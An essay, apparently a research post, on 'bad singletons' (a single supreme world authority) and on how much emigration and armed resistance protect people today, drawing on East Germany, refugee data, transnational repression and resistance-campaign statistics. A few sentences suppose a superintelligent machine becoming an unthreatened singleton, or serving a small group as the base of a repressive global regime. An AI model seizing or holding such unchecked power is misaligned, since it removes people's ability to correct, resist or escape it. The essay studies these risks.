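# Bad singletons: losing the chance to emigrate or resist in a world without rival powers

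## What is a singleton, and what would make one bad?

Writers on political theory and catastrophic risk call a world under one supreme authority a singleton. They worry about a bad one, meaning a singleton that oppresses its subjects, ruins them through policies nobody can correct, or collapses and takes the whole civilization down with it. In a world with many governments, a dissident whose government turns against her can try to cross a border. The police at home then lose most of their power over her, and she may be able to publish, raise money or send weapons to the people who stayed. In a singleton, the same rulers would govern her wherever she moved.

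How much to worry about a singleton depends partly on how well people are protected now by the chance to flee abroad or get help from a rival power. Many oppressed people never reach a border, and revolts often fail even with foreign help. If these protections are already weak, a singleton would take away less than the example of a dissident escaping abroad suggests.

### One agency at the top

In *What is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for any world order with one decision-making agency at the top. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, whether internal or external. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Control over territory matters to anyone hoping to leave, because the agency decides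 whether any part of it may govern itself.

Read strictly, this definition means that no revolt against a singleton can ever succeed, because a singleton can prevent every internal threat to its supremacy. A government that falls to a revolt was therefore never a singleton. But whether a revolt against a singleton could succeed ought to be an open question, not one settled by definition. Bostrom is looser later in the same note, where he writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", depending on how surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop. The "might" only makes sense if an agency can hold supreme power for a while and then lose it. So it seems best to read the first power as meaning that nobody can unseat the agency now, and to treat its permanence as a separate claim that needs its own argument.

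Bostrom counts world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship, as only one of many possible types of singleton. A superintelligent machine would qualify if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. So would a human mind that had been copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. He even allows for a singleton with no ruler, which could arise from the spread of a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people follow the code and can detect and punish cheats, the holdouts benefit from joining, and eventually everybody does. If the code is detailed enough to steer world society towards particular goals, Bostrom is willing to call the result an agency and hence a singleton. Anyone who wanted to resist it would have no ruler to overthrow and would face punishment from the people around them.

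A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform inside. In Bostrom (1998), a mailing-list message titled *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, he wrote that he was "still looking for a really good definition" but that the idea didn't imply unity of mind, and that a singleton could contain many independent minds. He added that the concept had more to do with global efficiency, and that it left open what the efficiency was for. A singleton might, for instance, adopt the goal of letting everyone pursue their own goals without coercion. In the later note, he compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democratic state, full of people who want different things, and suggests that a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it.

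A singleton could still have provinces, frontiers, passports and local governments that are hostile to one another. A person could leave a cruel province for a kinder one. This is internal exit, a move between regions under the same highest authority. She might be safe if the cruelty was the provincial government's own policy, but if the highest authority was behind it, the kinder province could shelter her only for as long as that authority allowed.

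Bostrom says that a government ruling the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Such a colony could shelter opponents or become a threat, and a supreme agency is one that faces no such threat. He also says that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. Free people elsewhere can therefore help only if they are near enough to take someone in or to intervene, and are willing to do so.

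A singleton is attractive because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, above all arms races and war. Bostrom adds a wasteful race to colonize space, and the danger that one state or clique gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against everyone else. He thinks that life originating on Earth will probably form a singleton of some kind eventually.

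### Oppression, ruinous policy and collapse

Bostrom grants that states go bad too, but he objects that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." A singleton can go bad in more than one way, and the people living under it would need different things in each case.

The most familiar way a singleton could be bad is through oppression. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a survey of ways humanity might destroy itself or its prospects, includes a "repressive totalitarian global regime". He imagines an intolerant world government, perhaps founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions, that becomes stable and realizes only a very small part of the good that an advanced civilization could contain. He suggests that a small group could set it up if they controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals. He lists this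 among scenarios that he thinks have substantial probability, though he offers no calculation. He measures badness here by the value that humanity would miss out on. People in the regime's prisons would measure it differently, and the chance to flee or fight matters most directly to them.

A government can also do lasting harm without persecuting many people. In the same survey, Bostrom describes a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and permanently stops technological progress, using surveillance or mind control to prevent insurrection. He models this on Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose rulers keep the population content. Such ruinous policy is a problem for any theory that relies on people escaping or rebelling, because contented people do neither. They lack a neighbouring society that tried something else and could show them what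 they had lost. Bostrom judged the scenarios in which progress permanently halts, taken together, to be much less probable than sudden destruction, and he noted that a society might become permanently static even without a world government.

Collapse is a different problem, in which the authority stops working. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* that central power brings a risk of "central suicide", a self-inflicted end that is either deliberate or an indirect result of broken thinking. He starts with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies if it ever turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. If the chance of a fatal mood is p each month, the chance of surviving n months is (1 − p)^n, so a monthly risk of one in a thousand leaves about a 37% chance of surviving all thousand. Hanson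 applies the same reasoning to a universal government, which would need roughly 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years if its mood changed once a second. In a decentralized world, he says, a power that destroys itself tends to lose its place and resources to others.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that each month carries the same, independent risk. A reader commented on the post that governments have ways of damping moods. In the United States, the reader said, a new mood has to last four years before its supporters have a majority in Congress. The same reader thought that political moods drift under various pressures and seldom flip to extremes, which would make a fatal one much rarer than Hanson's sum implies. Almost any constant risk is still fatal over a trillion years, but the objection weakens any estimate for the next century or two based on Hanson's illustration.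 Hanson also concedes that, even in a divided world, rivals no longer confine the damage once a single power is large enough for its suicide to take down civilization, as he thinks a nuclear power may be.

One kind of failure can lead to another. A ruinous policy may end in collapse, and a frightened government in decline may become oppressive. But they call for different remedies, as Hanson found. He had hoped that a world government might avoid collapse by adopting futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies using betting markets on their outcomes, and tying it to widely shared goals that a collapsing civilization could not meet. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he admits that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with bad values. Competence protects people from collapse but also makes an oppressor harder to escape, so a reform that made a singleton more durable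 would help only people who could live with its aims.

### What limits the damage today

But Bostrom also lists processes that limit the damage from some failures while the world has many states. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and scientific progress from elsewhere may eventually filter in. Its people may also see other countries doing better and get the idea of "reform or revolution" from them.

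The processes on this list do not all protect the same people. Competition may do little for the subjects of the failing state, who can spend generations getting poorer while their neighbours pull ahead. It mainly keeps the failure from spreading, since the state loses the power to impose its system on others. It can also put pressure on the rulers. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), argues that totalitarian states that coexist with freer ones must expose their potential successors to demoralizing outside influences or fall dangerously far behind their rivals. Emigration may help only those who manage to leave. Incoming technology can help people who stay, as when a country imports a vaccine it could never have developed. Intervention might free an entire population or kill a good part of it, depending on who intervenes and why.

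Bostrom says that these mechanisms "would not operate in a bad singleton", although he allows that a good one might keep some internal diversity as a precaution. His claim is nearly true by definition for most of the mechanisms. Without other states, nobody can overtake or invade the bad one, and no foreign country can receive its emigrants or send it inventions. The claim is weaker for the force of example. People under a singleton might still remember or read that their grandparents lived differently, and past societies can inspire revolutions just as existing ones can. To prevent this, the rulers would also have to suppress knowledge of the past. Perhaps they could, but that is a further assumption about their powers of censorship, which does not follow from the absence of rivals.

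Bostrom's whole list takes up one paragraph of a short conceptual note. He identifies processes that a singleton would remove, but he gives no historical cases and no estimate of how often any of them works, so we can't tell from his argument how valuable they are.

Armed resistance is not a separate item on Bostrom's list. The list covers what a divided world supplies, and people can in principle take up arms against a government without foreign involvement. But two of the items can support resistance. Foreign example can give people the idea of a revolution, and an intervening state can give them rifles, money, or a sanctuary, which is territory beyond the government's reach where its opponents can organize and train. How much rebels depend on such help is an empirical question that the definition of a singleton cannot settle.

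### Exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for leaving and fighting comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman observed that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organization or a country can leave, which he called exit, or speak up and try to put things right, which he called voice. Customers who change brands and refugees are both using exit. Voice ranges from letters of complaint, votes and protest marches to armed revolt. Loyalty, or attachment to the group, makes members more inclined to stay and fight.

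Hirschman's main example of exit is the United States, which he thought owed its existence to millions of decisions to leave Europe rather than stay and struggle there. Americans then did the same within their own country by going west. He quotes the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who called the frontier a "gate of escape from the bondage of the past", but accepts that for many people in the eastern states the chance to leave may have been more myth than reality. The settlers who did go west remained under one national government, at least in that government's view, so their move was an internal exit. Their example shows that internal exit can be valuable when the highest authority is tolerable.

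Leaving does not always help those left behind. Most of the people in Hirschman's American story did not intend to improve the communities they left or fight them from outside. He calls them immigrants rather than émigrés, and the difference matters here because a foreign sanctuary helps a resistance only if some of the people in it still care about home. Exit can even harm those who stay by removing their best complainers, so a dictator may be glad to see his critics go. Hirschman describes cases, including the Nigerian railways, where the customers who cared most about quality left and the service did not improve as a result.

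This suggests an argument for closing the exits, or at least for being less alarmed when they close. Hirschman thought that leaving the United States had long been almost unthinkable for most of its citizens (he excepted those whose forefathers came as slaves). When these citizens could no longer deny the country's faults, he thought, they turned to voice with unusual force. Turner similarly wrote that as the free land ran out, Americans looked more to government, formed parties on new lines, and demanded primaries and the popular election of senators. If people who cannot leave put more effort into reform, a world without exit might have more voice.

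But the Americans in these examples could vote, publish and form parties, so they still had a way to protect themselves after losing the frontier. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it, and that such a government could become authoritarian or totalitarian. People in a democratic world republic might follow the American pattern and, with nowhere else to go, fight harder to fix the place they had. A totalitarian regime, which tolerates no independent organization, would punish them for trying.

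## How much does the chance to emigrate protect people today?

The chance to emigrate could protect people in two ways. It lets those who leave escape a bad government, and it may make rulers behave better for fear of losing workers and taxpayers. Few people ever leave, so the second effect could matter to many more people than the first, but good evidence for it is much harder to find.

### How many people get out

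The UN population division's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (UN DESA, 2025) estimates that about 304 million people were living outside their home country in 2024, up from 154 million in 1990. They made up 3.7% of the world's population, compared with 2.6% in 1960, according to the Migration Policy Institute. These figures leave out people who moved abroad and later returned. The share who emigrate at some point in their lives is therefore probably higher than 3.7%, but we can't work out how much higher from a count of current migrants.

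Most of these migrants were not fleeing their governments. UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), the UN refugee agency's annual statistical report, counts 41.6 million refugees at the end of 2025, about one person in two hundred worldwide. The agency's press release, *With 7 in 10 refugees living in long-term displacement* (2026), reports that 5.4 million people fled to another country during 2025. Many were escaping a war, and famine or economic ruin can also drive people out, so even the refugee figures overstate how many people left to escape an oppressive government.

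A larger group fled without crossing a border. The summary *UNHCR reports 129.4 million displaced and stateless people, down from 129.9* (2026) puts the number of people displaced by conflict or violence inside their own countries at 68.6 million at the end of 2025, including 9.1 million in Sudan. Worldwide, there are about eight internally displaced people for every five refugees. Some will have wanted to stay near their land and relatives. Others could not reach a border or pay for the journey, and they may still be within reach of whoever drove them out.

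Seven in ten refugees are in long-term displacement, so escape is often only a partial rescue. Nearly 4.4 million refugees went home in 2025, according to UNHCR's *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026), and the total number of forcibly displaced people fell for the first time in a decade, to 117.8 million. Refugees can return because home has become safer or because the host country is no longer willing to host them, and these figures don't distinguish the two. Still, escape is very valuable to the people who manage it, even when their lives afterward are bad, because a refugee who spends ten years in a camp may have avoided death or ten years in prison.

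### What rulers stand to lose

*Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman 1978) describes an eighteenth-century hope that rulers would govern better if people or wealth could leave. The French statesman Turgot wrote in 1778 that the new United States, by offering asylum to the oppressed of all nations, would force European governments to be "just and enlightened". Montesquieu had earlier hoped for a similar effect from the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let merchants send their fortunes abroad without a trace. He thought princes who could no longer seize this wealth would have to govern well to keep it in the country. Adam Smith similarly argued that owners of movable capital would take it elsewhere if tax collectors became too inquisitive.

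This restraint only works if the ruler wants to keep whatever might leave. Kings wanted to keep merchants and their money, but a government that is persecuting a poor minority may be happy to see the minority go, in which case the threat of departure has no effect. Hirschman also notes that in his own day the rich often moved their money abroad to fight off taxes on their privileges or reforms meant to spread the gains from growth. So the people who gain from this restraint may be those who least need protecting, rather than those a government is mistreating.

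The chance to leave restrains leaders most directly where leaving is very easy. Hirschman quotes the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss on the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families would leave a chief who was too exacting, or who kept too many women for himself, and join another band. But Hirschman argues that a state cannot exist under such conditions. If citizens can leave this easily and do so whenever they are dissatisfied, either no large centralized authority forms or the rulers of an existing one fear for its survival. A state that faces mass departure can either become more attractive or stop people from leaving.

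Ireland and East Germany responded to emigration in opposite ways. Irish emigration, mostly to Britain, reached about 15 people per thousand a year between 1956 and 1961, the highest rate in a century. The Irish had long called emigration a safety valve, but now they talked of a country bleeding to death. Emigration became an issue in a parliamentary election for the first time, and in 1958 Ireland adopted a plan to develop its economy and keep people at home. Emigration dropped in the 1960s, although Hirschman leaves open whether the plan worked or Britain's troubled economy had fewer jobs to offer. East Germany, which was losing people to West Germany in the same years, built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving.

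Unlike East Germany's rulers, Irish politicians had to worry about winning elections. Emigration embarrassed a government that voters could already punish, and it gave them a specific complaint. Two cases can't prove a rule, but they suggest that emigration does most to restrain governments that already answer to their people, rather than the governments people most need to escape.

### East Germany before and after the Wall

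East Germany was a communist state from 1949 until it joined West Germany in 1990. It comes close to a natural experiment on emigration, because the way out was open, then almost shut, then partly open, then open again. Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, reports that the country lost about 250,000 people a year to the West in its first few years. At least three million Germans moved from east to west between the end of the Second World War and 1961. Most who left East Germany were young and well educated, and their departure hurt the economy and weakened the government's claim to be popular.

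East Germany in the 1950s is good evidence against the idea that the fear of losing people makes dictators gentler. Its rulers needed the people who were leaving, and they had a richer, freer competitor next door that spoke the same language. They responded in 1952 by making emigration illegal and fortifying the border between the two Germanies. People kept leaving through Berlin, where they could still walk from the Soviet sector into the western ones. In August 1961 the government walled off West Berlin, and emigration fell to between 25,000 and 40,000 a year. Many of those still allowed to leave were retired, sick or disabled, and the state was glad to be rid of the expense of supporting them.

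Anyone who wanted to leave legally had to apply for an exit visa, which was usually an ordeal. Officials normally rejected the first application to see whether the applicant would persist. Applicants lost their jobs or university places, and their relatives often suffered too. Lueders argues that this cruelty helped the regime screen people. The secret police could watch known dissidents, but they had trouble spotting people who kept their opinions to themselves and would join a revolt only once it looked likely to succeed. These people revealed themselves by going through with an application, and the government could then let them leave. Political scientists use the term "safety-valve effect" for the way a regime makes itself more secure by releasing its opponents.

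In 1983 outside powers forced East Germany to let more people leave. Western credit boycotts had brought the country close to bankruptcy, and West Germany offered it two loans of one billion marks each in return for easier travel and the removal of the automatic shooting devices along the border. The Soviet Union, which was hoping for a disarmament agreement with the West, pressed East Germany to accept new commitments on reuniting families. First-time applications to leave rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984, partly because some people applied on the grounds of joining distant cousins. About 65,200 more people left in 1984 and 1985 than would have left at the earlier rate.

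Lueders used East Germany's crime database to compare counties where many people emigrated in 1984 with counties where few did, before and after the wave. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that crime would have followed the same trend in both groups without the extra emigration. Relative to the low-emigration counties, ordinary crime in the high-emigration counties fell by about 9% and political crime rose by about 43%. The whole increase in political crime came from attempts to cross the border illegally. Across the country, the number of people recorded for such attempts rose from about 5,000 a year to more than 13,200.

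So letting people leave eased the pressure for a while, but then it encouraged more people to apply. Emigrants left behind friends who now had contacts in the West, and neighbours who had seen that causing trouble could get someone a visa. Some applicants displayed political slogans or tied white ribbons to their car antennas, and others repeatedly broke the law. Government officials complained in an internal report that "every permitted exit generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants".

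Crime is an imperfect measure of opposition, and emigration was not random across counties because the government chose who left. But the two groups of counties had similar trends in border crime before the wave, and Lueders found a matching rise in petitions about emigration, which makes the explanation fairly convincing. However, the new lawbreakers mostly wanted to leave too. Letting some people out made more people want to emigrate, which isn't the same as wanting better government.

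### How departures helped to bring down a government

In 1989, East Germans who wanted to leave finally found an open border. Hungary, another communist state, began dismantling its fence with Austria in May, and in September it let East Germans cross on their way to West Germany. Protests in East Germany were growing at the same time, above all in Leipzig. On 9 November the East German government opened the Wall, and within a year the country had become part of West Germany.

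Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, agreed that exit (mass flight) and voice (mass demonstrations) had worked together to bring down the East German government in 1989, each doing damage that the other could not have done alone. His 1970 book had treated exit mainly as a rival to voice. He returned to the theory after Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig who had watched the demonstrations at close range, pointed out that events there contradicted it.

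The East Germans who wanted to emigrate and those who wanted reform were sometimes at odds. Some demonstrators shouted "We want out" and others answered "We're staying here", and by early September the two groups were marching separately in Leipzig. Activists later told Hirschman that "We're staying here" could mean that they were staying although they didn't like it, or that the government would not get rid of them so easily. Because other people were leaving, staying had become a political statement. In either sense the slogan was a threat, and a government that had spent years getting rid of its critics by sending them abroad would have understood it.

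Pfaff argues in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* that the mass exit gave protesters a focal point. Most people who dislike a dictatorship will not demonstrate alone, so they need an event that everyone recognises at once as the moment to act. Departures had to be conspicuous to serve this purpose. The emigrants of 1984 had mostly gone without telling their neighbours, and Hirschman quotes a Protestant bishop who lamented that they left "secretly, softly, and silently". The departures of 1989 were public, and there were too many to miss or to dismiss as a few malcontents leaving.

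Emigration can also weaken protest by removing potential protesters. In an earlier version of *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, Lueders estimated that emigration in the mid-1980s reduced participation in the revolution that followed. Those who left were disproportionately young workers, who might otherwise have protested. People who stayed but later came to want to leave made up part of the loss. Earlier departures therefore reduced the protests of 1989, while departures that year helped bring people out. I think these effects are compatible because large, sudden and visible flight can show a whole country that its government is in trouble, whereas a steady trickle mostly removes the people who would have acted on that knowledge.

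Exit and voice can also overlap. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving together is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. Rebecca Scott, whose work Hirschman cites, found that after 1880 a substantial number of slaves in Cuba used voice to exit, winning their freedom by bringing legal charges against their masters instead of running away.

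### Does emigration make the home country freer?

Europe before the First World War may be a more encouraging example than East Germany. Millions of people sailed for America, including, Hirschman remarks, many actual or potential anarchists, socialists and revolutionaries. Over the same period, many of the countries they left were extending the vote and other civil rights. Hirschman suggests that rulers may have felt safer letting more people take part in politics because so many of the disaffected had gone. He also wonders whether the large migrations of workers from Greece, Portugal and Spain to France and Germany in the 1960s and early 1970s made it easier for the three countries they left to become democracies.

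Hirschman acknowledged that this idea would seem far-fetched to most people, and the evidence supports only part of it. He cites a study of Italy in the decade before the war, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. This fits the claim that emigration reduced militant protest, but it does not show that reduced protest led governments to widen the franchise. Europe was also industrializing and organizing trade unions in those decades, which could have produced the same result without emigration.

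Rulers in a dictatorship can benefit when their critics emigrate, because they face less opposition at home. They have often forced critics out, as when the Soviet Union expelled the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in 1974 and East Germany exiled the singer Wolf Biermann in 1976. Departures may also discourage people who never had a chance to leave. If the best organizers in a town are likely to be abroad by next year, their neighbours have less reason to think that a protest will succeed, and less reason to risk prison for it. Whether emigration helps or hinders reform could therefore depend on whether a country's rulers were already inclined to share power.

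### Who can't leave, and who isn't safe after leaving

All of this depends on people being able to leave. Lueders cites data showing that 79% of today's autocracies restrict their citizens' travel abroad at least somewhat, compared with 4% of democracies. Most of these restrictions are far less strict than North Korea's nearly sealed border. A government can refuse a passport to one journalist and let everyone else travel. This costs much less than sealing the border, and it stops the person who would have caused the government the most trouble abroad.

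Someone who gets out also needs a country that will let her in. East Germans were unusually lucky, because West Germany regarded them as its own citizens and took them in by right. Few dissidents today have a similar right to settle in a rich democracy. The *World Migration Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's migration agency, IOM, concludes that restrictions shift migration onto irregular and dangerous routes without stopping it. Those routes also cost money, and a farmer who has lost his harvest to a militia will struggle to pay a smuggler. Hirschman noted that differences in income and wealth make people's ability to leave very unequal.

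Some governments also pursue exiles. *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Freedom House, recorded 126 physical incidents of "transnational repression" in 2025. The term covers assassinations, assaults, kidnappings, detentions and unlawful deportations aimed at critics abroad. This brings the report's count since 2014 to 1,375. At least 54 governments, over a quarter of the world's total, have tried to silence dissidents in other countries. China was the leading perpetrator in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia (The Jakarta Post, *Transnational repression worsened last year*, 2026).

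The 126 incidents recorded in a year are very few compared with 41.6 million refugees. Even allowing for unrecorded cases, an ordinary refugee probably runs little risk of being kidnapped by her old government. But the victims are often the activists, lawyers and opposition politicians who would use their safety to help people at home, and an attack on one of them can frighten many others into silence. So this kind of repression may make it considerably harder for emigrants to oppose their old government from abroad, even if most can still escape it.

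Other governments often help with the pursuit. Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents, and both generally need help from somebody in the host country. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China, which has subjected the mostly Muslim Uyghur minority to a crackdown. The men had spent over a decade in Thai immigration detention, and third countries had offered to resettle them. A Thai deputy minister said that sending them back helped Thailand avoid "retaliation from China". Kenya also admitted helping Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi in 2024, and its officials defended the operation by citing the national interest and trade with Uganda.

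Some governments can pursue people abroad without a friendly neighbour's help by asking Interpol, through which 196 member countries share police information, to circulate a notice against them. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan linked 11 of the 2025 incidents to Interpol. Interpol calls its alerts for wanted persons Red Notices. Its 45-person vetting team handles an average of more than 10,000 of them a year and generally presumes that a member's accusation is reasonable. Two Salvadoran human rights lawyers in Spain faced extradition proceedings after one such request. Interpol eventually withdrew the notices, and Spain gave the lawyers asylum in 2026.

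Democracies rarely help foreign security services hunt their critics, and some actively protect exiles. In October 2025 the French police moved the founder of a Russian prisoners' rights group between safe houses until they could arrest the people suspected of plotting to kill him. But democracies also deport dissidents through their ordinary immigration systems. The United States sent back two Russians in 2025, an exiled dissident and an army deserter, and Russia arrested both on arrival.

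These cases show that exiles are not always safe once they reach another country. Thailand has its own army and police, and it still handed the Uyghurs over to China. A host government protects an exile only if it is willing to offend the government the exile fled, and a poor country beside a powerful neighbour may decide not to do that for one dissident. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan find more incidents in host countries surrounded by autocracies than in those surrounded by democracies. Exiles who cannot afford to travel far are likely to end up in countries surrounded by autocracies.

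### What is left for the people who stay

Even without overthrowing their government, people who stay can benefit from those who left. East German households received about 25 million parcels a year from the West, and some emigrants joined West German organizations that campaigned for people still trying to leave. A woman in Leipzig with a brother in Hamburg might get coffee and advice on filling in a visa application. This help made life under the government easier to bear, but it did not make the government behave better.

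Political protection is much less dependable. East Germany lost millions of people, and its rulers responded by building a wall. When they eased their control in 1983, they were short of money and under pressure from West Germany and the Soviet Union, so outside leverage did more than people's wish to emigrate had done in two decades. Emigration did help to free the people who stayed, but not until 28 years after the Wall went up, when Hungary was willing to open its border, West Germany would accept everyone who came through, and the East German leadership did not fire on the crowds. A dissident today can count on few of these conditions. Leaving may save her life, but the people who stay can expect much less from it, unless so many leave at once that the government can neither stop them nor manage without them.

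## How much does armed resistance protect people today, and how far does it depend on outsiders?

Most people under a bad government never leave the country, and some of them take up arms. They occasionally win, most easily when the government they are fighting is small.

### A county machine in Tennessee

*The Battle of Athens* (Lones Seiber, American Heritage, first published 1985) describes how the political boss Paul Cantrell and his allies ran McMinn County, Tennessee, for ten years. The sheriff and his deputies earned a fee for every person they locked up, so they boarded passing buses and fined sleepy passengers $16.50 for drunkenness. At elections they took the ballot boxes to the county jail in Athens and counted the votes in secret. The US Department of Justice investigated in 1940, 1942 and 1944, but nothing came of it.

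Soldiers returning from the Second World War ran their own candidates in 1946. Their campaign manager telegraphed the governor and the US attorney general for help in holding a fair election, and neither replied. On election day, 1 August, deputies seized the veterans' poll watchers, shot an elderly black farmer in the back when he tried to vote, and took ballot boxes to the jail. That night a group of veterans broke into the National Guard armory, took seventy rifles and two sub-machine guns, and besieged the jail, where about fifty deputies were going through the ballots. The deputies surrendered in the early morning, after the veterans started throwing dynamite. Nobody died, and the veterans' candidate for sheriff won by 2,175 votes to 1,270.

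The veterans had beaten only a sheriff, not Tennessee or the United States, and during the siege they worried they might spend the rest of their lives in prison if the National Guard arrived before the jail fell. According to a local history on RootsWeb, the governor mobilized the State Guard but never sent it to Athens, perhaps because units full of former soldiers might have refused to fire on other former soldiers. He then appointed the veterans' candidate as sheriff. Only the deputy who had shot the farmer faced charges.

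So the higher authorities ignored the veterans before the fight and accepted the result afterwards. Rebels against a national government can't hope for this, because their opponent has no higher authority above it that could accept the result. A national government can also bring in troops from distant regions, who have no friends among the rebels. And its leaders have more to lose. Cantrell escaped from the jail and went back to running a bank with his brothers, but a dictator who expects to be hanged if he loses has a strong reason to keep fighting.

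Even this victory had limits. In January 1947, four of the five leaders of the veterans' party complained in an open letter that they had got rid of one political machine only to see a stronger one taking its place.

### How often campaigns succeed

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to bring down a regime, drive out an occupier or secede. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this test, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones succeeded.

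*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. It used a slightly different test of success, under which a campaign had to bring about the government's overthrow or the territory's independence within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, the success rates were almost the same as before, at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. Another 12% of the violent campaigns won something less than their goal, and 61% failed.

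Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have done much worse recently. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones have succeeded. The success rate of violent campaigns has been falling since the 1970s. Governments have become better at infiltrating protest movements and provoking them into violence, but Chenoweth attributes the decline in nonviolent success mostly to changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7% of a country's population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010.

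A failed rebellion can leave people much worse off. Waging Nonviolence (2017), a news site about protest movements, reported Chenoweth's finding that governments carried out mass killings in 68% of violent campaigns between 1955 and 2013, and in 23% of nonviolent ones. The decision to take up arms can't explain the whole difference, since people also have a reason to arm themselves when their government is ready to massacre them. But an armed revolt today would still have a small chance of winning and a large chance of provoking mass killings.

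These success rates don't measure the chances of a movement that is just starting, because of how the campaigns were selected. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their list probably leaves out nonviolent movements that governments crushed at the start, which would make peaceful protest look more successful than it is. Most of the violent campaigns came from a list of wars that each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. That list leaves out revolts that ended quickly with few deaths, whether the army crushed them or they won.

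Armed campaigns may also lose more often because they face more ruthless governments, since people often turn to guns after the police have shot at their marches. Stephan and Chenoweth tried to allow for this by looking only at campaigns that the government had met with violence, and by adjusting for how democratic the government was. The nonviolent campaigns still had more than six times as many successes for each failure as the armed ones. This is good evidence that peaceful methods have an advantage. However, the data record only whether a government used violence, so a government that clubbed demonstrators is counted the same as one that bombed their towns.

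Many struggles are neither wholly peaceful nor wholly violent. The African National Congress used both peaceful and violent methods against apartheid in South Africa, and the Syrian uprising of 2011 began with demonstrations and turned into a civil war. A campaign can also succeed without making anybody freer. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, won Cambodia's civil war in 1975 and went on to kill at least a fifth of the country's people.

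Counts of campaigns also leave out cases where rulers hold back because they fear revolt. If a king cancels a tax because he expects a rebellion, the threat of armed resistance has worked, but there is no rebellion to count. Resistance might therefore protect more people than the success rates imply, though nobody seems to know how many more. Fear of revolt may also lead a ruler to hire more police.

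### What rebels get from across the border

A government's army normally has to stop at the border. *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict* (Salehyan, 2010) explains why this helps rebels so much. To defeat an insurgency, an army has to clear an area of fighters, hold it, and win over the people who live there. It can't do this in a neighbouring country without violating that country's sovereignty and risking a war, and it has few informants there. Meanwhile, the rebels can train, store weapons, and recruit from refugee camps.

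In his research on civil wars since 1945, Salehyan found that a majority of rebel organizations had operated from sanctuaries in neighbouring countries, according to The North Texan, his university's magazine. In an earlier article, *Transnational Rebels*, he argued that foreign bases make civil wars more likely to start and to continue. This does not imply that the bases help rebels win, because a group can survive in a border camp for decades without ever threatening the capital.

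Some governments shelter rebels to hurt a rival, while others are too weak to evict them. The sanctuary lasts only until the host is both willing and able to act. Bhutan spent years trying to persuade Indian insurgents to leave its territory, then attacked them in December 2003 with considerable help from India. It was the Bhutanese army's first military action in 140 years. Like the Uyghur men in Thailand, rebels can lose their refuge when a powerful neighbour puts enough pressure on the host.

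Foreign governments can also send money and weapons. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, open military or economic aid from a foreign state multiplied a violent campaign's ratio of successes to failures by 2.81. Leaving partial successes aside, this would raise a 20% success rate to about 41%. The result is shaky because it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual standards. International sanctions on the government had an effect of similar size on violent campaigns, with equally weak evidence.

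Neither foreign aid nor sanctions detectably changed a nonviolent campaign's chance of full success. But when the security forces stopped obeying orders, the ratio of successes to failures was 46 times as high. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that foreign money may weaken a peaceful movement, because its leaders come to rely on their sponsors and neglect supporters at home, or because the government can portray them as foreign agents. Armed groups need fewer active supporters and can take what they need from the people they control, so the same problems may hurt them less.

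### Three rebellions

The Warsaw Rising of 1944 shows what can happen when effective help doesn't come. On 1 August, with Soviet troops close to the city's eastern suburbs, the Home Army, the main Polish underground force, attacked the German occupiers. Only a fraction of its fighters had guns. The rising lasted 63 days, and the Germans killed roughly 150,000 to 200,000 civilians. They then emptied the city and demolished most of what was left.

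Historians still argue over whether the Soviet army could have taken Warsaw that August, since it had just made a long advance and the Germans were counterattacking. Stalin's other decisions are harder to excuse. Until mid-September he refused to let British and American planes land on Soviet airfields after dropping supplies, and most planes that reached the city had to fly from Italy and back. He wanted a communist Poland, and the Home Army answered to a Polish government in London.

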